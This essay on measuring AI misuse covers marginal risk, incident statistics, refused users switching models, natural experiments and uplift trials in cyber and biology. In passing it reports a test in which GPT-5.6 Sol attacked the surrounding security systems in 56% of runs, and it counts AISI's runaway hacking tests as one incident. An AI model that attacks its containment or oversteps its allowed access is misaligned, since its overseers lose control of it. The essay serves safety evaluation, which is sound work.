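*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of Kapoor and colleagues' analysis. For the fake bank email, an analyst would specify who is attacking whom and how, estimate how much of this fraud occurs without open models, and list existing defences such as spam filters. The analyst would then look for evidence of additional fraud, assess how hard it would be to defend against, and state the remaining uncertainty and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that many earlier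 studies had skipped some of these steps, and that the evidence of marginal risk was weak for several kinds of misuse. They expected this assessment to change as models and defences improved.

The same framework applies to safeguards on closed models. Suppose a fraudster succeeds in 2% of attempts with a search engine, 5% with a free open model and 6% with a new closed model that has no safeguards. The closed model adds 4 percentage points over the search engine but only 1 over the open model, so safeguards on the closed model can lower the fraudster's success rate by at most 1 point while the open model remains available.

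Measuring each new model's risk against the previous release can hide a large cumulative increase. If ten successive models each raise the risk by 10% over the one before, every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, even though the total risk has grown to 2.6 times its original level. A claim of low marginal risk should therefore specify both the baseline and its date.

### How many incidents would it take?

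The worst harms are rare, so even a long record without an incident may prove little. If the chance of an incident is p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If no incidents occur in 1,000 trials, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The rule also applies to tests. OpenAI reports that Astra never attacked the surrounding security systems in a test where GPT-5.6 Sol did so 56% of the time. If that test had 100 runs, Astra's true rate could still be 3%.

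A change in the rate of harm is harder to establish than the rate itself. Suppose a country records 20 serious AI-assisted frauds in the year before a safeguard and 10 in the year after. If the safeguard made no difference, the year in which each fraud fell is like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 10% of the time (two-sided p ≈ 0.10). That isn't significant at the usual 5% level. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 79% to a rise of 12%. The second year's count would have to drop to 8 for the change to be significant.

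A safeguard that halved the rate from 20 incidents a year to 10 would pass this test less than half the time. If the starting rate were one incident a year, researchers would need roughly 45 years of records before the safeguard and another 45 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate had halved. Waiting that long is impractical, and both the models and the criminals would change in the meantime.

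These calculations assume that incidents are independent, which is often false. In November 2026 an attack on one Japanese company, Plaid, caused data breaches affecting about 2,200 other companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). An analyst could count that as one incident or as 2,200. When one event can cause many incidents, yearly totals vary far more than they would if incidents were independent, so detecting a safeguard's effect takes even more data.

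### Where do refused users go?

Even when incidents are common, it is hard to measure how much harm a safeguard prevents, because people refused by one model can use another. Suppose a model refuses to write scam emails for 1,000 fraudsters, 900 of them get equally good emails from another model, and the other 100 give up. The developer sees 1,000 fewer frauds involving its product, but there are only 100 fewer worldwide. The developer can't tell from its own records whether this happened or all 1,000 gave up.

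Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include hacking, surveillance and a network of fake dating apps built to defraud users. Only one case, which was illicit distillation (using a model's answers to train another model), involved the more capable Fable or Mythos models. The others involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

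Strong safeguards on Fable and Mythos could explain this, but so could other factors. The newer models were available for less of the period, fewer people had access to Mythos, and users who evaded the safeguards may also have evaded detection. Criminals may also have found the older models good enough, in which case stricter refusals on the newest models would have prevented little of this misuse.

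Disrupting an operation may not prevent its harm either. When Anthropic bans a fraudster's account, the fraud stops if the fraudster depended on Claude, but is only delayed if another model can do the same work. A delay still has some value, since the police may catch the fraudster in the meantime. To measure that value, someone would have to follow the fraudster after the ban, and Anthropic can't see what happens on other companies' systems. It shares intelligence with authorities and other companies where it considers this appropriate, which might help them trace fraudsters who switch to another model.

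### What if several causes act at once?

Suppose a model's refusal and a bank's spam filter would each have stopped the same scam. If we remove only one, the other still protects the customer, so the measured harm that each one prevents is zero. Someone who evaluated the safeguards one at a time could therefore conclude that both were useless, even though the customer would lose the money if we removed both.

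Some crimes need several conditions together. A break-in may require both an AI hacking tool and a server that its owner forgot to update. Removing either would prevent the break-in, so each accounts for 100% of the harm, and the shares add up to 200%. It therefore makes little sense to ask what percentage of such a crime AI caused. It is more useful to ask how much harm would remain if one condition changed and the others stayed the same.

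For Anthropic's threat report, investigators assess how much more harm attackers caused with AI than they would have caused without it, considering the speed, scale and depth of each operation. Investigators who know a case well may be able to tell that a small group could not have attacked so many targets without AI. But unlike researchers running a randomised uplift trial, they have no comparison group working without AI, so they have to rely on their judgement. The report also covers the most notable and novel cases rather than typical misuse, so the average effect of AI could be much smaller.

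### Did tests predict the cyberattacks of autumn 2026?

In 2026, AI models improved sharply on hacking tests and cyberattacks rose sharply, within months of each other. In April, the UK's AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke into a much harder network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

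Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, one of which took just over five hours and an estimated $50 of computing. With only 12 runs, the true success rate could be as low as 78%, which would still be a large advance. The models had their safeguards switched off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave them a head start.

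Meanwhile, on 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Martin gives no number for the rise. The attackers were using software designed for authorised security testing, which lets an AI agent search for and exploit weaknesses. They ran it on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers.

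Japan has figures on leaks of personal information, which companies there must report to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering them. The table uses figures from Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), with daily averages added.

| Period | Reported breaches | Average per day |
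|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

The average number of reports per day rose fivefold between September and early October, far too much to be chance variation in independent events. But some of the rise may come from attacks on shared providers, because one attack on a cloud service can lead many of its customers to report a breach. If every company affected by the attack on Plaid filed a report, that attack alone would produce more than the 2,094 reports the Commission received from April to mid-October.

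Some of the rise may also come from a change in reporting. On 7 October, in the middle of the period, the Commission published an alert to businesses about large leaks (Personal Information Protection Commission (2026), *Response to Large-Scale Leaks*). The alert could have led companies to check their systems and find older breaches, though there is no direct evidence that it did. But the figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so the true total is probably higher.

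The figures also don't show how many of the attackers used AI. *Double Trouble* says only that many of the breaches are thought to have involved AI. A rise in both countries at about the same time makes a common cause more plausible, and cheaper AI hacking tools are a good candidate.

The tests of hacking ability were of some use as a warning. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said that AI would transform cyberattacks within months, and attacks rose within months. But this is only one successful forecast, and it included no number that could have proved it wrong.

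The Zero Energy result poorly explains the rise, because AISI tested something different from what attackers did. It tested two of the strongest closed models, without safeguards, on a well-defended network. According to the NCSC, the attackers used cheap models and exploited no new weaknesses, and ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything it saw. One typical weakness was a forgotten access key, which an agent can find in minutes. Running an easier test on cheaper models might have given a better warning. Testers tend to lose interest in a test once the best models pass it, but the danger to ordinary companies may grow most when cheap models begin to pass it.

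Refusal scores are no better at predicting harm. OpenAI announced Astra's higher refusal rate on 1 September, and attacks rose in the weeks that followed. The rise might have been larger without refusals, so it doesn't show that they are useless, just as a fall wouldn't have shown that they worked. A criminal who runs an open model never encounters OpenAI's safeguards. One who buys resold access to a closed model avoids identity checks and account bans, but the model can still refuse. To estimate what refusals prevented, we would need to know how many attackers used each route, and how many tried a closed model first.

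The rise in attacks also took a long time to become visible. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* that experts still had not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise to September. A developer that checked for harm in October, a month after changing its safeguards, could have concluded that attacks were not rising.

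### What do existing records count?

Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents, but each collection depends on somebody noticing the incident and connecting it with AI. The AI Incident Database relies on submitted reports, which editors review. The OECD's monitor gathers incidents automatically from news articles. Both help show what kinds of harm occur, but their totals can rise just because journalists become more interested in AI. A victim who receives a well-written scam email usually can't tell that a model wrote it, so ordinary harms like this are among the least likely to be recorded.

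The unit of counting also varies. The AI Incident Database counts AISI's runaway hacking tests as one incident, though it lists 19 separate actions by two models. In Japan, the private MM Research Institute counted 237 data breaches in all of November, fewer than a third of the reports the regulator had received in 16 days of October. The number of incidents is also a poor guide to their size. Of the 830 reports in early October, 588 were of breaches affecting fewer than 100,000 people each, and four were of breaches affecting more than 10 million each.

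With two lists, it is sometimes possible to estimate how many incidents are missing from both. Suppose one database has 300 incidents, another has 200, and 60 appear in both. The second database then contains 20% of the first one's incidents. If it also contains 20% of all incidents, the total is

N = (300 × 200) / 60 = 1,000

Ecologists use this method to count fish by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. It works if appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other. AI incident collections violate this condition because they rely heavily on the news. Both include the famous cases and miss the obscure ones, so the overlap is too large and the estimate too low.

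Legal duties to report can reduce dependence on journalists. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and California's SB 53 has a similar requirement for large developers. But a developer can report only what it learns about, and a fraud victim has no reason to contact the company whose model wrote the scam email. Outsiders benefit only if the authorities publish the reports or statistics based on them. Japan's regulator first released preliminary breach statistics in 2026, although companies had already been filing reports.

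Developers have the most detailed records, because they can search their users' conversations for misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June. After each answer, Claude follows an added instruction to state whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

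These are good figures for finding cases to review, but they don't turn the number of flags into a count of misuse. Suppose 100 in a million conversations are harmful. The method would flag 78 of them, plus about 10,000 harmless ones. In principle an analyst can correct for the false alarms:

True rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In practice, the correction fails when misuse is this rare. A rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.01% would add 100 false alarms, more than all the real cases the method caught. Having people review the flagged conversations would help, but they wouldn't see harmful conversations that both the method and the stronger classifier missed.

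Better detection can also look like more misuse. If a company goes from finding 50% of harmful conversations to finding 78%, its count rises by 56% even if its users' behaviour stays the same. Such a rise is plausible, since Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. An outsider who saw a jump in Anthropic's reported cases after June could not tell whether misuse had increased or the company had become better at finding it.

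The method could still help a lot in testing the second link between a score and harm, which is the link from the model's tendency to its behaviour in use. It records both the kind of request and whether Claude refused. If Anthropic published each model's refusal rates on real harmful requests, researchers could compare them with benchmark refusal rates.

### Are there natural experiments?

A natural experiment occurs when some outside event gives a safeguard to one group and not to another, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the groups are. Researchers can then compare how harm changed in each group:

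Harm prevented = (change without the safeguard) − (change with it)

Suppose scams rise from 100 to 150 in a country where a model has no new filter, and from 80 to 100 in a country where the model has just received one. Subtracting the second increase from the first gives an estimate of 50 − 20 = 30 scams prevented. This estimate is correct only if, without the filter, scams would have risen by the same number in both countries. If they would have risen by the same percentage, the second country would have had 120 scams, and the filter prevented only 20.

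Upgrades to safeguards rarely let researchers measure how much harm the safeguards prevent. OpenAI has strengthened its protections against hacking with each model launch since February 2026, so the safeguards and the model's abilities change on the same day. A useful experiment would change only one of them.

*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that classifiers meant to catch requests about biological weapons were inactive for contractors' conversations for 11 months. Even if none of the 133 million exchanges led to an attack, the rule of three implies that the rate could still be as high as one attack per 44 million exchanges. If ordinary users had 10 billion exchanges a year, that rate would mean about 225 attacks a year, so the sample could not show that the classifiers are unnecessary. Contractors are also less likely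 than anonymous users to seek help with a weapon, because their employer knows who they are. The lapse could reveal more about the model's behaviour than about attacks, because Anthropic could check how often the model refused without the classifiers.

A safeguard's effect is easier to measure when the harm is common and visible. In January 2026 xAI restricted image editing by its chatbot Grok, after people used it to undress others in photographs. The company first limited the feature on the social network X to paying subscribers, and later blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Much of the output was public, so outsiders could count these images on X before and after each step. A large, immediate drop would be good evidence that the restrictions changed what Grok produced on X.

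A fall in the number of images after xAI acted would be weaker evidence about harm to the people in the photographs, because users could have switched to a different app or shared images privately. xAI also acted at the height of a public scandal, when the number might soon have fallen anyway. Counts from other image tools over the same weeks would help, since a rise would suggest that users had switched and a fall would suggest that interest was fading. A more direct measure would be the number of people who found altered images of themselves on any site, though many victims never learn that such images exist.

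OpenAI may be able to run a better comparison without withholding protection from anyone. It applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher risk. If it uses a numerical risk score with a cut-off, accounts just above and just below the cut-off should be almost equally dangerous, but only those above it get the stricter refusals. Any sudden difference in later misuse at the cut-off would then be an effect of those refusals. The comparison could also cover harm outside ChatGPT if investigators could link accounts to recorded crimes. That would require companies and the police to cooperate, and enough crimes linked to accounts near the cut-off.

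## How does an uplift study work, and what can it show?

Natural experiments on harm depend on luck, but researchers can deliberately test an earlier step, whether a model makes people better at a harmful task. Uplift is how much better people perform a task with a model than people who have only other resources. An uplift study measures this like a drug trial, by giving the model to some people and not to others.

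Not everyone uses "uplift" this way. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI as uplift, while the UK's AISI uses the word to mean help that AI gives bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model, measured without human participants. Readers who see "uplift" in a release document should therefore check whether the study had a control group.

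### The design, step by step

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot helps inexperienced criminals to defraud bank customers.

1. They choose a threat and a harmless stand-in for it. Here, participants write an email from an invented bank, and the researchers send it to volunteers who have agreed to receive test scams at unannounced times.
2. They recruit people who resemble the feared criminal, in this case adults with no experience of fraud or marketing.
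3. They randomise. A coin toss decides whether each participant gets the chatbot plus the internet or the internet alone. Skill and motivation then balance out on average, so a difference too large for chance must come from access to the chatbot.
4. They grade the results blind, so that nobody who judges an email knows which group produced it.
5. They compare the two groups' success rates, using a rule that they fixed before seeing any results.

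*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a large uplift study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and used written attack plans that nobody carried out as a stand-in for real attacks. The team invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable participants. For every domain except nuclear, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a degree in the subject. Each participant played an attacker with a written life history and a fixed budget.

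One group planned with internet search only, and another with the model. The third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second, so the study could measure help with inventing a plan separately from help with improving one. At least two technical and two operational experts graded each plan without knowing whether a model had contributed. The team counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the grading scale, for new and revised plans alike. Only the radiological plans showed a material improvement.

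### Ratios and differences

If a share p₀ of the control group succeeds and a share p₁ of the group with the model succeeds, there are two common ways to express the uplift:

Risk ratio = p₁ / p₀

Absolute difference = p₁ − p₀

The table compares two invented trials. Its last row shows how many people each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.

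| | Hard task | Easier task |
|---|---|---|
| Success without the model | 1% | 30% |
| Success with the model | 3% | 50% |
| Risk ratio | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Absolute difference | 2 points | 20 points |
| Extra successes per 1,000 attempts | 20 | 200 |
| People needed per group | about 770 | about 93 |

The model helps more with the hard task if we compare the ratios of success rates, but it helps ten times as much with the easier task if we compare the differences. A developer could announce that its model "adds only two percentage points" to success on the hard task, a critic could reply that it triples the success rate, and both would be right. An extra 20 successes per 1,000 attempts at the hard task would be a catastrophe if that task is releasing a deadly virus, while an extra 200 at the easier task might be tolerable if it is forging concert tickets.

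The absolute difference is more useful than the ratio for estimating harm, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the number of extra successes. But both measures may be different for other people. For example, a model that triples a novice's 1% chance of success can't triple an expert's 40% chance. Studies should therefore report both success rates, so that readers can calculate either measure.

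### What does a study with people add to a benchmark?

A benchmark can show that a model knows how to do something, but not whether people ask the right questions, notice bad advice and manage to carry out the good advice. An uplift study tests these things together, so it gives evidence on part of the third link between a score and harm, which is whether the model's behaviour changes what a person can do.

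*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding a condition in which the model does the task alone. Suppose people succeed 10% of the time alone, the model succeeds 60% of the time alone, and people with the model succeed 30% of the time. A benchmark would measure only the 60%, whereas the study would also show that the model tripled people's success rate and that people using it still succeeded only half as often as the model did alone.

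A trial of software developers shows how much the two kinds of evidence can differ. In early 2025, AI models did very well on programming benchmarks, and earlier experiments with artificial tasks had found that AI saved programmers time. Becker, Rush and colleagues tested whether AI also saved time on real work in a study for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, and for nearly every task a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI.

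Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Economics experts had predicted savings of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. The result applies to experienced people working on large projects they know well, and Becker and colleagues warn against extending it to other settings or later models. But it shows why an uplift study needs a control group. If the researchers had only asked participants whether the model helped, they would have concluded that it saved time when it had slowed the work.

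METR began a repeat of the trial in August 2025, covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI cut task time by 18% among ten developers from the first trial and by 4% among 47 new ones, though both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown. The larger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The study therefore lacked the people and tasks for which AI probably saved the most time. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. It believes the true savings were larger than its estimates but can't say by how much.

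One way around this is to give everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make model-training software run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. However, this design measures only how much the newer model adds to the older one.

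### Which way do the errors run?

Dangerous tasks are hard, so few participants succeed and most trials are too small to detect a difference between people with the model and people without it. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies, and the median study discussed had 110 participants. Suppose a trial of that size splits participants evenly, and the true success rates are 1% without the model and 3% with it. Even if nobody in the control group succeeds, at least six people with the model would have to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant. The chance of that many succeeding is less than 1%.

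Such a trial will almost always find "no significant difference", and readers may take that as evidence of safety. When it does find a difference, it will exaggerate its size, because six successes out of 55 is 11%, nearly four times the true rate. Grading each stage of a task gives more information per person, but a better score on the early stages may not lead to more completed attacks.

Stand-in tasks can make uplift look too large or too small. They overstate it if they leave out the hardest parts of the real crime. For example, a participant can write a plan without having to obtain materials, handle them safely or avoid the police. Stand-in tasks understate uplift if the model would have helped with a different route to the same harm. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on routes that nobody studied.

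Uplift studies probably understate the absolute difference because their participants lack malicious motives. A volunteer paid for a day's work may give up where an obsessed attacker would continue for months, and people who give up early rarely succeed with or without a model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that good incentives may change performance dramatically.

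The participants' education matters too. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) assumes that most studies will use college students, who are likely to be motivated and to know something about AI already. On a writing task, students may do so well unaided that the model adds little, although it would help a less educated fraudster a lot. On a laboratory task, they may understand advice that would baffle a typical criminal, in which case the study will overstate the criminal's uplift.

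If participants are unskilled at using the model, an uplift study underestimates how much it could help practised users. One of the experts interviewed expected little uplift for a complete novice, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use AI. Researchers can train participants first, though the results could then overstate what an untrained attacker would achieve today.

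Uplift also looks too small when people in the control group use AI. Suppose 10% of people succeed without a model and 30% with one, but a quarter of the control group secretly uses a chatbot at home. The control group's success rate rises to 15%, so the measured difference falls from 20 points to 15 and the ratio from 3 to 2. This is harder to prevent than in a drug trial, where patients can't easily buy the experimental drug. Search engines now contain AI too, and Becker and colleagues let developers use them even for tasks without AI. Some researchers lend participants restricted laptops, or offer an amnesty at the end so that people who cheated will admit it and their data can be excluded.

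Participants also know which group they are in. People with the model may try harder because they expect to do well, and people without it may become discouraged, which would make uplift look too large. Uplift can also look too small if people with the model become complacent. Blind grading doesn't solve this, because the expectations affect the work before anyone grades it.

Testing a model with its safeguards off overstates what an ordinary user of the released product could do, since that product might refuse to help. It gives a better estimate of what an attacker could do after defeating the safeguards or stealing the model. Leaving the safeguards on can understate what a determined attacker could do, because volunteers may accept a refusal that the attacker would get around. Safeguards can also change during a study. In one cybersecurity study, researchers noticed that what appeared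 to be the same model had begun to refuse more often.

Comparing safeguards directly would be more informative. After the radiological result, Amazon added safety training and updated its content filters. In follow-up tests, Gupta and colleagues found that the model no longer exceeded their thresholds. Uplift may not have fallen to zero, but this is evidence about people's performance, which no refusal rate could provide. A trial could go further and randomise participants to the same model with or without its safeguards. If people were less able to do the task with a model that refused more often, this would support using refusal scores to measure protection.

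Finally, the models tested are often outdated by the time a study appears, so the study usually underestimates current uplift. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalysed a 2025 laboratory trial that had found no significant overall uplift. The models in the trial made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and they answered badly written questions less well. But free alternatives also improve, so a new closed model may add less than an old study suggests.

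### Should uplift studies become routine?

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that developers should report uplift as regularly as benchmark scores. They reviewed nine public evaluations of harmful tasks. Four gave no sample size, and the samples in the others ranged from 15 teams to 100 people.

They propose a standard measure, the uplift ratio:

U = performance with the model / performance without it

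For success rates, uplift (U) is the risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI help divided by the rate without it. A study should be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, for example U = 5. That would take about 470 people per group if 1% succeed unaided, but about 31 if 10% do. A developer that wants to claim safety should also have to show that the plausible range for U lies below a limit fixed in advance, since a non-significant result doesn't establish this.

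If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has created a new ability, which deserves the highest level of scrutiny. But in a small trial, an infinite U could easily be due to chance, so it needs a confidence interval like any other result. If the model makes no difference and everyone has a 1% chance of success, a trial with 50 people per group still produces an infinite U about 24% of the time.

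Researchers also disagree about how much evidence of uplift to demand. Gupta and colleagues tightened their significance test because they compared many measures at once. With ten independent measures and no real effect, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 40%. Vaccaro and colleagues object that strict corrections can hide real dangers, and that missing a catastrophic risk is worse than raising a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* favours a threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would raise the number of people needed per group for the hard task in the table from about 770 to about 1,300. A strict threshold makes sense when a company is advertising that its model improves people's work, but it wrongly puts the burden of proof on showing danger when a company is deciding whether a model is too dangerous to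 release.

Cost is the most obvious objection to routine studies. The Amazon study needed dozens of specialists, who graded each plan four to six times. As an indication of budgets, the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* describes a $3.4 million grant for research into how well benchmark scores track real laboratory ability. A human trial also can't simply be rerun on the next model, as a benchmark can, because the researchers would have to recruit new people.

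Trials are also slow. Ethics review, the experiment and the interpretation can take weeks to months, during which developers may release several new models. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest predicting uplift from cheap benchmarks:

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Each B is a benchmark score, and each β is a weight estimated from past trials. Developers would run human trials only as spot checks, or when the predicted uplift exceeded a limit. This would give benchmarks a tested connection to what people can do, but far too little data exists to estimate the weights. The nine evaluations contain only nine uplift ratios in total, from different tasks and with sample sizes that are mostly small or unreported.

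Secrecy makes it harder to collect more evidence from uplift studies. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, three were not expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons. Published summaries can leave out details such as whether participants had a day or a week to do the task. Vaccaro and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to keep secure registries of studies. Approved reviewers could then check the methods without making dangerous details public, though outsiders would still have to trust the reviewers.

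The ethical objection is the hardest to answer, because researchers cannot let volunteers carry out a real attack. Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing whether uplift on a safe task predicts uplift on a similar but more dangerous one. But no ethics board would approve the most dangerous tasks, so researchers would still have to judge whether the results apply to real attacks. The standard they suggest in their appendix is also low. They would accept a correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the two tasks, which would mean that uplift on the safe task explains about 6% of the variation in uplift on the dangerous one.

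Even a perfect uplift study would measure only what people can do with a model, and harm also requires intent and opportunity. In the invented fraud trial, the researchers supplied the recipients and the participants risked nothing. A real fraudster has to find victims, move the stolen money and avoid arrest, and most people who could write a convincing scam email never try. A rise in success from 30% to 50% means 200 more frauds if a thousand people make one attempt each, but the study doesn't measure how many people would try. That number may also depend on what people believe AI can do for them. The developers in METR's study thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, and would-be criminals could also misjudge their chances.

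## What have uplift trials found, and had benchmarks predicted it?

In early 2025, AI models began to outperform specialists on tests of practical biology. One of these, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers troubleshooting in laboratory work with viruses. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took it, even though they answered questions from their own specialties, according to METR (2026).

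*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the format of this test. Each question has 4 to 10 statements, and the test-taker must pick out all the true ones. A random guess would be right about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% of the time with ten, so the models' scores reflected real knowledge. Those scores gave people good reason to expect that a novice with a chatbot would do much better in a laboratory than a novice without one.

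Before 2025, such tests were useful mainly because a low score helped to rule out a risk. A model that knows less than experts probably can't replace an expert adviser. METR points out that the tests stopped serving this purpose once models beat the experts. But a high score doesn't show that the risk is real, because no novice takes part in the test.

Early uplift studies were too small to settle the question. Zhang and colleagues mention that some studies before theirs had only eight to ten participants. A classroom exercise in 2023 showed that chatbots could lead non-scientists to information with dangerous uses, but Gupta and colleagues note that it had no control group. In a 2024 RAND study, 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with a model from summer 2023 and some with only the internet, and the plans did not differ significantly in quality (p = 0.64). The same year, OpenAI tested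 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. GPT-4 improved the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was significant. Anthropic found notable uplift when it tested whether Claude Opus 4 helped novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and this contributed to its decision to release the model under stricter safeguards.

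Most of these studies tested written plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the few public studies of hands-on laboratory work were very short or had at most ten participants. The paper describes a much larger trial by the nonprofit Active Site.

### What happened in the laboratory?

Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

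The five tasks were micropipetting (measuring very small amounts of liquid), cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Together they model making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but they use a harmless virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked.

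The group with models could use any current model from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. For the control group, Active Site blocked all known AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. Four of the 76 people in the control group later admitted to occasional AI use, but leaving them out did not change any conclusion. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before the random assignment, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

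The preregistered main outcome was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) succeeded, so there was no sign of uplift (P = 0.759). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

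In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at cell culture, compared with 55.3% of the control group. The difference narrowly missed significance (P = 0.059) on a one-sided test, which looked only for improvement. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and significant (P = 0.025). However, that analysis excludes dropouts and is one of several comparisons, so it is weaker evidence than its P value suggests. People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

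Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. In outline, it treats each attempt like this:

Log-odds of success = ease of the task + skill of the person + effect of having AI on that task

The team assumed that AI's effects on the five tasks are similar, so a clear result on one task informs the estimate for another. They estimated that AI access multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of any improvement. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, and it depends on the similarity assumption, but it uses much more of the data than an analysis of only the nine people who completed the core tasks.

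AI also seemed to help people get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after micropipetting into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on every step except the last one in molecular cloning. For each task, the estimated probability that AI improved progress was between 81% and 96%. This is some evidence of uplift for a patient attacker, since someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen, but it could also just mean that models help people start projects they can't complete.

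### Had anyone predicted this?

The trial is unusual because forecasters recorded their expectations before they knew the results. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table shows their median forecasts for the core tasks and the assumption Active Site used to decide how many people to recruit.

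| | Success without models | Success with models |
|---|---|---|
| Active Site's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

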